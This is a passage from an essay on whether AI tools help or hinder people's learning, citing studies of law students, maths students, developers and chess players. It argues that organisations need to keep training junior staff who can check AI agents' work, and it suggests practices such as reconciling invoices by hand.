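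In a trial with law students, some had access to AI for an initial task and then worked without it on comprehension and application. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that the researchers concluded AI neither harmed nor promoted independent reasoning. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, an interview with one of the researchers, is more positive and says that students who used AI early did better later. When everyone revised a memo with AI at the end, weak memos improved but strong ones got worse.

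Some benefits may also last at work. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) cites a call-centre study in which staff who had used an AI assistant still handled chats faster during its outages than they had before they got it. Chess players who trained with computers gained about 11 rating points a year, though mostly at the lower levels. A chess computer acts as an opponent, so the player still chooses the moves, whereas a coding agent can do the whole exercise.

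This difference probably explains much of the disagreement. Fan describes a trial with about 1,000 high-school students in which a standard chatbot raised scores on mathematics practice by 48% but lowered scores by 17% on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127%, with no detectable harm to exam scores. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so the difference in results can't be due to better students choosing to ask for hints.

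Employers can't assume that agents will help people learn in this way, because agents are usually given work to finish, and people under time pressure are likely to let them finish it.

### Where will future assessors come from?

Junior staff have traditionally learned to judge work by doing it, making mistakes and being corrected. Cline (2026), in *Who learns to think like a lawyer*, writes that reviewing a legal document takes the expertise that drafting used to build, so a junior who starts as a reviewer lacks it. An experienced lawyer notices that a memo misses an important case partly because she once missed one herself.

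Cline's argument is theoretical, but the silent-defect experiment supports its premise, since advanced programmers fixed far more defects than beginners. The patent-lawyer trial suggests that experience affects how much people learn from AI. Yao reports that when the lawyers worked without AI at the end of the trial, only the senior lawyers did better on average than the control group. Juniors' scores were more often either good or poor, which the researchers took to mean that AI sped up learning for some and replaced it for others.

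Juniors may also have fewer conversations in which a senior can notice what they've misunderstood. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of junior developers, 12 of 13 accounts described asking AI how to write something instead of asking a senior colleague. The juniors still asked seniors about business rules, project conventions and design, so seniors may spend their time on better questions. Some juniors protected their learning, for example by refusing to use any function they didn't understand.

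A company may not notice a shortage of assessors until it is too late to prevent it. Suppose a finance department needs ten assessors, loses one a year, and takes five years to train a replacement. It needs about five people in training at any time. If it stops hiring juniors, the five already in training will fill the vacancies for five years, so no shortage will be visible. The first unfilled vacancy will appear in the sixth year, and a junior hired then will need five years of training.

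This calculation assumes the job stays the same. If agents become much more reliable or other systems can check them, the department may need fewer assessors. It would then have trained a few people unnecessarily, which is probably a smaller problem than having nobody who can tell that a table is wrong.

### What a department can do

| Practice | Example for the invoices | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
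| Attempt some of the work before delegating it | Reconcile 20 invoices by hand, then compare the results with the agent's | In a trial with 968 people described by Fan, practising empathic communication with AI feedback improved it by 0.98 standard deviations. Nobody there supervised an agent |
| Ask for hints or explanations | Ask how to tell a credit note from a duplicate before asking for a list of either | The randomised trial in high-school mathematics |
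| Work regularly without the agent | Do one supplier's account by hand every month | Little direct evidence. The Polish doctors regularly worked without AI and still found fewer adenomas |
| Review under supervision | A senior accountant shows the junior which defects they missed and what would have exposed them | The improvement after feedback in the silent-defect experiment, which had no comparison group |
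| Test people without AI before giving them authority to approve | A junior reconciles a small account alone before signing off an agent's work | Observational evidence from programming contests |

Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Yao couldn't observe AI use directly and instead looked for its likely traces, such as solving more problems at the first attempt with less trial and error. For most users, stronger traces were associated with slightly slower improvement. This wasn't the case for those who had reached elite contests that prohibit AI, perhaps because the qualifying rounds had excluded people who let AI do their practice. Unusually good first attempts can have other causes, so the study offers modest support for testing people without AI.

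In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 19 of 20 developers interviewed said they built up their understanding of unfamiliar work before handing it to AI, 15 of them by asking AI for explanations. One who didn't could check how the finished program behaved but couldn't check its code.

The easiest way for the finance department to start is to combine the first and fourth practices. Before opening the agent's table, a junior processes 20 invoices by hand, including a few credit notes and foreign invoices, and then explains every difference to a senior accountant. At the old rate of 400 invoices in sixteen hours, processing the 20 takes about 48 minutes. The discussion corrects the junior's mistakes within the hour and also identifies defects in the agent's work.
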